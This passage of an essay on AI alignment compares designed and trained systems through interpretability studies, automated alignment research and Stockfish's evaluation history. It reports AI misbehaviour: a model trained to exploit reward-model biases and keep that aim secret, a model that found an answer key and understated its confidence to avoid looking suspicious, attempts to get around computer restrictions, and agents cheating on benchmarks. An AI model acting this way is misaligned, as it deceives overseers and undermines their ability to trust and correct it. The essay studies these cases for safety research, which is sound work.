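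In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then rhymed with the new word up to 63% of the time. In the other 13 models, this replacement had almost no effect. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line, and replacing the activations there changed the rhyme in all but the smallest of them.

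Information about the rhyme was readable in Llama-3.1-70B at the line break, so researchers using only probes could have concluded that the model was using a plan when it wasn't. Ma and Rui also cite Maar and colleagues (2026), who used another kind of intervention and likewise found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word.

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the information to the line break. Replacing only what those heads carried changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% figure has an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%.

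Even in Gemma, the plan constrains only one word, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model compares several candidates for it. Changing the rhyme also doesn't change the overall task, since the model still writes a rhyming couplet.

### Search with the goal as an input

None of these experiments gave a general search a new goal. But the three game networks are a poor test of Wentworth's proposal, because each was trained on only one kind of goal. In the Sokoban network, the goal and the method of reaching it seem to have developed together, as we would expect from Shah's objection.

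Networks can learn to take a goal as an input if training varies the goal. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, analyse transformers that receive a list of connections, a target and a starting place. The network then writes out a depth-first search, which means that it goes to a neighbour it hasn't visited or, if there is none, goes back one place and tries again. In the maze from the beginning, with d1 as the target, it might start at a1 and write:

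```
b1  a1  a2  a3  b3  c3  d3  d2  d1
```

If the prompt gave a3 as the target instead, the same search would stop after `b1 a1 a2 a3`. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough to do this efficiently, and that gradient-based training on carefully chosen examples can produce a network that also works on new graphs. They also prove that deeper networks can look further ahead before each step, up to 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps with k layers, or 129 with ten. This last result shows only that suitable weights exist, and their proof about training covers only two layers.

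This is a learned search with a replaceable goal, but people chose the algorithm and trained the network on written examples of it. The search steps also appear in the output, so researchers don't have to find them in the activations. To test retargeting properly, researchers would have to train a network on many goals without showing it how to search, find the search and the place where the goal enters it, and set a goal absent from training. To pass, the network would have to keep pursuing that goal without further edits.

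## Understanding a network after it has been trained

According to premise 3, nobody can inspect a trained network well enough to be confident that it pursues what people wanted. The rival view is that researchers can, and the maze and Sokoban analyses show that they can work out at least part of the method a small network uses.

### The programs that training may find

The case for understanding a network after training is strongest if training produces something like a program, because then there is a method to read. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman (2026) argues that it does. He defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. He thinks deep learning succeeds because gradient descent finds simple programs that explain the data, and does so without listing programs one by one.

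His clearest example is a small transformer that learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. It trains on perhaps 30% of the possible pairs. It soon gets all of these right but does no better than chance on the others, as a lookup table would. If training continues, accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to almost 100% within a few thousand steps, even though the training loss was already near its minimum.

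Researchers examined the weights and found that the network had learned to place numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and to add them by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. To get from an angle to an answer, the network scores each candidate c for the sum of a and b with several terms of the form

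cos(2πk(a + b − c) / P)

where P is the number of positions on the circle and k is a frequency. Here are some scores for 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, using two frequencies:

| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With only the first frequency, 3 would score almost as well as 2, but the second frequency separates them. Researchers removed these pieces from the real network and observed the effect, which confirmed that the network uses them.

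Furman's other main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Its early layers detect edges, and later layers detect parts such as wheels, windows and car bodies. A neuron that responds to cars takes its input from the neurons for those parts. The network reuses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object, much as a programmer reuses a function.

He also gives a mathematical reason to expect such structure in general. To approximate every smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε, a network needs at least roughly

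ε^(−d/r)

adjustable numbers, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, ten inputs require about 100,000 numbers and a hundred inputs require about 10⁵⁰. A large photograph has a million pixels, yet networks of practical size classify photographs well, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman thinks this structure is composition, but he accepts that there is no definitive proof.

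He also accepts that clean examples are very rare and could be exceptions. When other networks look messy, he suspects researchers are using the wrong tools. He compares these researchers to neuroscientists who study the chip in an old games console by measuring and disabling single transistors. This method would not reveal the programs the chip runs, because one transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound.

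A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory first took Furman to mean only that programs are a kind of curve, and objected that "program synthesis" already had an established meaning. Furman replied that his claim was more surprising. He meant that a procedure that looks like curve fitting behaves like a search for simple programs, even though nobody put simplicity in the loss. The commenter then wondered who would deny this, but expected networks to be about as modular as living things, with many separate parts and many strange connections between them.

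If the commenter is right, Furman's argument gives little support to the rival view. Even if the argument is entirely correct, the comparison with the games console also counts against inspection, because the neuroscientists fail even though the program exists. FunSearch's c14 was already written in Python, and experts still had to study it from the outside.

### Turning a trained network into Python

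Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that carries out the rival plan automatically for very small networks. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a set of numbers that acts as memory:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)
yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ the hidden state and yᵢ the output. MIPS works as follows:

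1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many settings compute exactly the same thing. For instance, doubling every number in the hidden state makes no difference if the weights that read those numbers are halved. MIPS converts the weights to a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
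3. It extracts a finite state machine, meaning a device with a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them. The hidden states usually form tight clusters, and a procedure called an integer autoencoder works out which whole numbers the clusters stand for. If they are at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2.
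4. It looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables for f and g.
5. It puts the formulas into a loop and prints the result as Python.

One network learned to add binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from the right. Its hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits of memory. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling them and kept the one that gave the shortest program. With the variables tidied, the program is:

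```
carry = 0
for c, d in zip(first, second):
    digit = carry ^ c ^ d
    carry = carry + c + d > 1
    output(digit)
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 (11 in binary) and 1 (01), the program first reads 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. It then reads 1 and 0 with the carried 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. Finally, it reads two zeros with the carried 1 and outputs 1, so the answer is 100, or 4. This is the method people learn at school, although nobody had told the network about carrying.

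Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the opaque network they started with, which might still differ from the program on some untested input. But people can run the program and discard the network, in which case training serves as a method of program synthesis.

The second step, simplification, makes the resulting program much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has received, the simplified version leads to a Python program that stores those numbers in five variables and returns `a+b+c+d+e`, which makes the method obvious. Without simplification, the method is harder to see because the Python program starts from constants such as 198 and 483, mixes its variables together and returns `-d + 483`.

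MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write each program directly from examples, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, and extraction still worked only about half the time. Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong numbers in a table, so no simple formula fitted it. Others failed because the network stored information as a continuous quantity and had no clear set of states, as in the task of finding the most common digit so far.

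The largest hidden state any task needed had 81 numbers. Michaud and colleagues suggested extending the method to transformers, larger networks and other kinds of data, but nobody seems to have done so.

### A game with a hidden objective

Researchers can't yet turn a large language model into a short program, but they might find the model's target without explaining the rest of it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with an auditing game, which comes close to the blind trial that would best settle premise 3.

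Researchers trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models. They first trained it on artificial documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of those biases. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just 47 habits. The researchers also trained it to keep this aim secret.

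Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them found it. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The successful teams talked to the model, searched its training data and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

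This is good evidence that inspection can find something that conversation doesn't. But the training data contained documents that openly discussed the biases, so a team with one good clue could search for the rest. A target that arose by accident in ordinary training would have no such documents. The teams also had good reason to suspect there was something to find.

### Reading large models in words

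Sparse autoencoders caused great excitement in 2023, when researchers used them to find recognisable concepts in small models, but the results on large models were less impressive. Different teams obtained different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to represent God might activate on text unrelated to religion. On practical tasks such as lie detection, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods.

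Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took another approach in July 2026, when they studied representations that a model can put into words. For each activation in a middle layer, the method computes how much the model's tendency to say a particular word would change if that activation rose slightly. The average over about a thousand prompts removes most of the influence of any one context:

v("France") = average of ∂(score for "France") / ∂(activations)

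The result is a direction, with one number for each activation. When the model's activations point strongly in this direction, the model is close to producing the word "France", even if it never does.

The researchers tested this on questions with an unstated intermediate step. To name the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, Claude has to work out that the country is France. The representation of "France" became active although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "China", Claude's answer changed to match. The method therefore passes, in a large language model, both the prediction and causality tests that researchers applied to the Sokoban network's plans.

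The method is designed to find what a model could say. A network may also do a great deal of processing that never comes close to producing a word, just as people keep their balance without being able to describe how. If a target affects behaviour through that kind of processing, the method could miss it.

Anthropic has also used a model that translates activations into English sentences. During testing, researchers noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had come across an answer key. According to the translation, Claude decided to report low confidence in its correct answer because high confidence would "look suspicious". An auditor would want to know this, but the translator is itself an opaque network, and such models tend to guess when they can't interpret an activation.

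Another result from the Mythos tests shows how a partial explanation can mislead. When researchers examined cases in which the model tried to get around restrictions on its computer, they found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive rather than less, apparently because they had helped it recognise that an action was too risky to take. The researchers had correctly identified what the features represented, but not their role in the decision.

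### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Analysing trained networks is slow, which counts against the rival view if many large ones need checking. AI agents might do much of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested agents on the question Bush and colleagues had studied: whether their Sokoban network forms plans and how these guide its behaviour.

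Six agents received the trained network but not the original findings, and had no internet access. They ran experiments, published papers for one another and had to commit to a line of research for a minimum period. Before the experiment, Du and Chung divided the original findings into 11 parts. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. Other agent systems with the same time for experiments recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%.

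The agents were better at reading concepts with probes than at using those concepts to change the network's behaviour or explain its mechanism. For example, they did not discover that the network plans both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. This weakness matters for premise 3 because, as the rhyming experiments showed, a probe can find information that a network never uses.

One of the original paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings. Three-quarters received 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concentrated on minor details. Research without known answers requires judging which questions are worth pursuing, and the agents often did this badly.

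There are reasons for some caution about this result. Chung co-wrote both this paper and the Sokoban paper that served as the answer key. The Sokoban paper appeared in 2025, so the models behind the agents might have been trained on it, although the systems that did much worse used the same models. A language model did most of the marking, though a blinded expert largely agreed with it. Still, agents that recover most of a published analysis of a small network are an advance, and they could examine many more networks than people can.

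### Fixing behaviour without explaining it

For Anthropic's automated alignment researchers project in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes the work.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed methods and used them to train a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

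(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third gets zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on every failure those researchers addressed. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%. The released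 version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

None of this required the agents to understand why a model misbehaved. They had to write a short paper on each method before testing it. These papers describe a training procedure and why it might work, but don't have to identify what inside the network caused the failure or what replaced it. A few methods drew on interpretability, such as those that edited an internal direction connected with refusing requests. But the agents kept a method if its score was high, whatever the explanation.

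For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. A model trained this way could learn a general tendency to answer truthfully, or only to resist pressure that resembles the training examples, and either would raise its score. Chen and colleagues found that improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce improvements elsewhere, which suggests that such a method can change the measured behaviour without changing its cause. They used several benchmarks and a separate behavioural audit to make this less likely.

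They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents retested the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance, and some tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of these attempts became a reported method.

The project shows that people can reduce known failures without understanding them, which is valuable. But premise 3 is about harmful targets that nobody has thought to test for. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main obstacles, since agents can't improve a score that doesn't exist. Hacker-Opus looked aligned in evaluations with no clear grader, so judging by those evaluations, it might have seemed to need no repair.

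### Training networks that are easier to read

A middle course is to keep training networks but change the training so that the result is easier for people to read. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In an ordinary network, almost every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so following one calculation means following thousands of connections.

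One of these networks learned to close quoted text in Python code with the matching quotation mark, and the researchers could trace the whole method. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head then copies the type of the opening mark to the place where the text should end. The network could still do the task with only these parts, and it failed without them.

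For another task, the network had to track how deeply brackets were nested. The researchers found that it averaged evidence about open brackets over the text, so they predicted that a long text would dilute the evidence and cause mistakes, which it did. They had used the mechanism to work out when this part would fail. That is much closer to how we understand a heuristic in A* than most interpretability results get.

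On average, the parts of a sparse network needed for a task were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. However, sparse networks require roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same ability. Larger sparse networks offer a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had not kept them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. If an ordinary network costs $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost about $100 million even at the lower estimate, and few developers would pay that while their competitors train ordinary networks.

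The interpretability company Goodfire wants to control what a network learns from each example, an approach it calls intentional design. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company's own account of its plans, places this approach between accepting any method that gives the right outputs and writing the program by hand.

Its worked example is a text that solves arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a network better at arithmetic, but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire breaks the gradient into the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature it computes

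average over the text of a · (f · g)

where a is how active the feature is, f is its direction and g is the gradient. The product f · g is large if the update would move the network a long way along that direction. A language model or a person could then read the features' labels and choose to keep arithmetic but leave out pirate speech.

Deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this by not working directly against what the model learns from the data. For example, it reduced a language model's false claims by using a probe that detects them to supply a reward. The probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can't earn the reward by rearranging its own activations. According to the company, the method kept working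 over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect false claims in the trained model.

These are early results from a company with an interest in their success, and it admits that its methods handle only fairly simple behaviour. The labels also become unreliable as training changes what the features represent. Wentworth's argument about labels applies fully here, because an update marked "arithmetic" may contain something else that nobody has noticed.

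Developers also risk losing an independent check if they train a network until a tool finds nothing wrong, because a clean result from that tool is then weak evidence that the network has no problems. Goodfire suggests using low-compute tools during training and different, more thorough ones before release. This would help if the tools failed for different reasons, but the company acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks store concepts.

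### How much understanding is enough

Researchers have no agreed standard for deciding when they understand a network well enough to trust it. A complete explanation of how a small network closes quotation marks covers only one small part of its behaviour. An explanation of a large model might account for 99% of its behaviour but omit the 1% that matters, and researchers can't tell from the percentage alone which part is missing.

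Researchers are divided over how to respond to this difficulty. Neel Nanda, who led the analysis of the modular addition network and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, announced in late 2025 that near-complete reverse-engineering would no longer be his team's main goal. The team would instead choose problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first and measure progress on concrete tasks. Gao replied in defence of full understanding, arguing that it would let people tell whether good behaviour will last in new conditions, and that work on sparse networks shows steady progress towards it.

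Nanda's approach is more likely to produce useful tools soon. But researchers can measure progress only on tasks whose answers they already know, so it is hard to say how well the tools would do against a target nobody anticipated. Gao's goal would satisfy premise 3, but so far only very small networks come near it. A model's reasoning is an easier source of evidence, but it is also getting worse. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

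The auditing game gives a rough idea of how far we are from showing that audits are reliable. All three teams with full access succeeded, but if each had only a 37% chance of finding the hidden target, all three would still succeed 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The result is compatible with a method that misses more than half of all hidden targets. To show with the same 95% confidence that audits catch at least 99% of them, researchers would need about 300 successes in a row. The hidden targets would also have to resemble those that training produces by itself, and nobody knows what these look like.

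Premise 3 is therefore true of large networks, given the tools available in 2026, but MIPS's binary adder shows that it isn't true of every network. It could become false for large networks if agents learn to explain mechanisms as well as they read concepts, or if sparse networks come to need much less compute. People who design their optimisers also have reason to hope for this, because systems like KataGo rely on trained parts.

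## Whether designed systems can match trained ones

Nobody can yet inspect a large trained network well enough to trust it, so the case for designed optimisers now depends on premise 5, the claim that designed systems can be powerful enough, soon enough.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit large amounts of computation eventually work best, by a wide margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. Methods that can use the extra computation then overtake those that depend on their designers' knowledge. Researchers nonetheless tend to plan as if the available computation were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a system.

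In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems that did much more calculation. In computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

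Gédéon and Segerie, who proposed building AI systems through reviewed changes to plain code, reply that following Sutton's bitter lesson requires computation and search but not deep learning. They are right about search, since the 1997 chess program Sutton cites was a designed optimiser in which learning played little part. But Sutton says that both search and learning keep improving with more computation, and they leave out learning.

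He also calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex", and wants people to build only the methods that discover those contents. A hand-written world model breaks this rule, but program synthesis can satisfy it, because a computer finds the program. However, if Sutton is right about the complexity, any program that captures enough of the world will be too complicated to understand, even if it is written in Python. The Bitter Lesson is therefore a weaker objection to hand-written search than to the hope of understanding the world model that the search uses.

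His evidence is a handful of historical cases, all about performance. They don't show how much performance people would lose by insisting on parts they understand. Chess gives a rough measure of that loss.

### Stockfish before and after its network

The chess engine Stockfish has two main parts: a search through moves and replies, and an evaluation that scores the positions where the search stops. The search uses alpha-beta, a method that skips moves that can't affect the decision. Suppose the engine has found one move that guarantees at least a draw. If it then finds that the opponent has a winning reply to a second move, it rejects the second move without examining the other replies.

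Until 2020 people wrote both parts. The evaluation combined chess concepts such as where the pieces stood, how active they were and what stage the game had reached. Gédéon and Segerie report that between versions 1 and 10, Stockfish's Elo rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

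1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 780 points gives an expected score of almost 99%, so in this case people made a program vastly stronger without making it longer. Version 11, the last with only a hand-written evaluation, was about 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught neural program, according to Stockfish's developers.

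However, the developers gained some of this strength by testing and tuning the evaluation in games between versions of the engine, rather than from chess theory. Like the constants in FunSearch's c12, a number in the evaluation might have its exact value only because that value won more games.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a trained evaluation, NNUE, which saves time by recalculating only the parts of the network that a move affects. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 games against the hand-written version. The network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring 63%, a lead of about 93 Elo points. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* gives a larger figure for the whole release, which included other changes. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) reports a similar gain of about 100 points from a trained evaluation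 for Chinese chess, though it replaced a much simpler hand-written one.

The first network had only four layers. It learned to predict the score that the hand-written evaluation it replaced would give after a moderately deep search, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains. The network took about twice as long per position, but its better scores more than made up for the lost speed. Later networks learned from another network instead. The developers trained Stockfish 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero. For the current version, Stockfish 19, a Leela network rescored hundreds of billions of positions.

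The developers kept the old evaluation for five releases in case it gave them ideas for improving the network or the search, but it didn't. In 2023 they deleted it, which removed roughly a quarter of the code and lowered the engine's rating by about 2 Elo points. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* describes the old evaluation as probably the best of its kind but unimportant for the engine's strength. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, was the first to rely entirely on networks for evaluation. People still write and improve the search, so the engine is now a neurosymbolic system like KataGo. *PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,692.

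### What the readable evaluation cost

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) provides figures for estimating how much more computation the hand-written evaluation needs to match the trained one. The researchers adjusted how many positions Stockfish 15.1 could search until it played as well as a fixed version of Leela. It needed about 81,000 positions with the trained evaluation and about 4.1 million with the hand-written one, or 50 times as many. (Another passage gives the larger number as 1.4 million, which would make it 17 times.) If the network still took twice as long per position, Stockfish needed roughly 9 to 25 times as much computing time with the hand-written evaluation to play equally well.

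The extra search, rather than the readable evaluation, seems to have made the engine more consistent. The researchers checked whether it gave equivalent positions, such as mirror images, the same evaluation on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores for mirrored positions differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases with the network and 1.4% with the hand-written evaluation. When the researchers limited the hand-written version to searching 81,000 positions, it was no more consistent than the network and sometimes less.

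Chess partly supports premise 5, because a designed system was far better than any person and could match a trained one if given more computation. But the developers gave up the readable evaluation for a gain of about 90 points, which shows that an excellent designed part can be replaced by a trained one that is only moderately better. They had no safety reason to keep the designed part, so their choice doesn't show what people would do if understanding mattered more.

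Chess is also unusually favourable to designers because the rules are exact and search is very effective. Gédéon and Segerie concede that no one built a program that mastered Go or the ImageNet photographs without deep learning. They are most uncertain about whether a plain-code or hybrid system could ever beat AlphaZero, or GPT-2, an early language model. Nobody seems to have written a plain-code program that matches GPT-2.

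### MIRI's attempt at new foundations

MIRI's programme had a much broader aim than playing chess. It grew out of work that the researcher Benya Fallenstein had begun around 2015, and it became a priority in 2017. MIRI wanted to find new foundations for optimisation, identify parts of thinking that could be transparent as thinking, and experiment on alignment problems. Its staff built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a language suited to mathematical reasoning about programs.

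Soares called the immediate goal "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared one possible outcome to interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, it would calculate that the square root of a number between 2 and 2.1 lies between 1.41 and 1.45. This is no faster than ordinary arithmetic, but the user knows how large the error can be.

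The comparison helps explain why MIRI could say it was not trying to beat machine learning on efficiency. A slower optimiser with known limits might still be worth having. It would satisfy premise 5 if it could do what people needed and nobody deployed a stronger, unsafe one first.

MIRI kept most of its results private partly because it feared that insights into safe optimisers might also help people build unsafe ones. Its researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't expect to publish, and Soares saw little use in explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. He admitted that secrecy would make it harder to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism.

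In its review of 2018, MIRI described progress as steady and significant but much slower than it wanted, partly because of ordinary software difficulties. By the end of 2019 it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep the programme as their main focus. In MIRI's 2020 update, Soares listed three possible causes: mistakes in execution, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the theory. Slow progress was also a reason to stop, given how soon MIRI thought artificial general intelligence might arrive. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the research. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory.

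How much this failure should change an outsider's mind depends on how likely the programme was to succeed if its idea was sound. Suppose an outsider thought the idea had a 50% chance of being feasible and that, if it was, a small team had a 10% chance of success in the time available. The failure would lower their estimate of feasibility to 47%. If they had expected a 60% chance of success, it would lower the estimate to 29%. Because of the secrecy, nobody outside MIRI can choose between these figures with much confidence.

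The people who lost hope knew what MIRI had tried and had been among the idea's strongest supporters, so their judgement deserves some weight. It counts most against the "soon enough" half of premise 5, because they thought the work was going too slowly.

### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder, published a critique of highly reliable agent design, an older line of MIRI's research. The aim of that research was a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, perhaps something like a more realistic AIXI. It was separate from the software programme, although Soares said both tackled the same sort of problem.

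Dewey agreed that people should worry about advanced AI systems they couldn't describe well enough to trust. But he knew of no one who had used such a complete description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought early advanced systems might well resemble the machine learning of the time, which would be very hard to connect to such a theory. Most AI researchers outside MIRI weren't enthusiastic either, including some who took alignment seriously.

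He gave a mature version of the theory a 20% chance of helping significantly if people did little other alignment research. He lowered his estimate to about 10% to account for an approach he thought more promising, which was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted funders to support some of MIRI's work, partly because few others were likely to.

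Soares replied that theoretical work by Bayes, Shannon and Turing had proved useful in the way he hoped MIRI's would. He thought AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that researchers already used.

Dewey's doubt about applicability has held up well, since the most capable systems in 2026 are trained networks. His preferred alternative has a less clear record. He quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that an AI system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Such knowledge did not stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the incident isn't a direct test of Dewey's proposal, which was to train the reasoning itself to meet with approval.

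### How messy intelligence is

The commenter who told Skalse that intelligence is messy made much the same claim as Sutton. The commenter suggested that people might be able to understand a capable system only in very general terms, for example as the product of approximate Bayesian inference on an enormous dataset. If so, nobody could build one from understood parts.

Stockfish is a counterexample in one narrow field. Gédéon and Segerie also point to researchers who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, so people can separate out and explain some of what a network learns. However, grandmasters already have the skill to apply a new concept, and programmers would have to write down that skill too.

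A commenter on Ruthenis's agenda estimated the cost for much more general systems. Ruthenis had defended his plan for a readable world model by pointing out that people can already retrieve and reason with concepts such as cats, trees and grammar. He argued that people would gain a great deal of new knowledge if they understood a superhuman world model as well as they understand their own.

The commenter agreed, but thought this was nowhere near enough to compete with ordinary AI. Science as a whole advances by steps people can explain, because scientists have to share them, but a single scientist's progress often depends on a taste for good problems, and nobody can put that taste into words. The commenter's wild guess was that making a system readable would set it back about four GPT generations, so a readable world model from GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6.

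Four generations would mean a factor of 10,000 if each took ten times as much computation as the last, or 100 million if each took a hundred times as much. The measured factors are smaller but still large. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation needs 17 to 50 times as many positions, and OpenAI's sparse networks need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The commenter's figure is much less reliable than these, but a general world model would also have to cover far more than a chess evaluation does.

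### When models write the code

When Gédéon and Segerie made their proposal in 2024, the labour required was an obvious obstacle. They estimated that Google's code had taken 30,000 engineers 20 years, or 600,000 years of work, and hoped language models would eventually be able to write systems on that scale.

Models have since taken over much of the coding. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it measures how much code Claude wrote, not how difficult the code was or how well anyone understood it before accepting it.

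Reading code is now harder to scale than writing it. At the 200 lines an hour that Gédéon and Segerie assumed, a reviewer can read 1,600 lines in an eight-hour day. If models wrote 100,000 lines a day, a company would need more than 60 reviewers to read them, without allowing time to work out how the pieces interact.

Automatic tests can replace some of this reading. When Stockfish's developers deleted the old evaluation, they played 100,000 games at a time and measured a loss of about 2 Elo points, with an uncertainty of about 1 point. But those games measured average strength. The same test could easily miss code that went wrong in a single rare position, which is the kind of failure a safety reviewer has to worry about.

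Faster coding also hasn't produced readable replacements for the networks themselves. Anthropic and its main competitors still build their leading systems by training. This may be partly because few people have tried anything else, but faster coding only helps if a person or model can work out how to express the task in code.

### Buying more time

Many proponents respond to the shortage of time by calling for slower development of the most capable systems. MIRI has moved its main effort to policy and communication, and now wants an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* argued that if people can't speed up alignment work, they have to slow down work on capabilities. Gédéon and Segerie also want a multinational agreement to confine powerful AI systems to laboratories.

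A slowdown would help with both halves of premise 5. Designers would have more time to work, and their systems wouldn't need to be as strong if nobody could deploy stronger ones.

The main objection is that such an agreement would be hard to keep. Gédéon and Segerie call this kind of coordination very unstable and say the world doesn't seem to be heading towards it, although they consider it necessary with or without their own plan. The agreement would also become harder to keep as computation got cheaper, because many more organisations would have to comply. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million in ten years.

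Even if an agreement held, it might not favour designed systems. The extra years it provided would help if MIRI's programme failed for lack of time, but not if its theory was wrong, and Soares couldn't say which. People who study trained networks would get the same extra years, and their methods are already improving.
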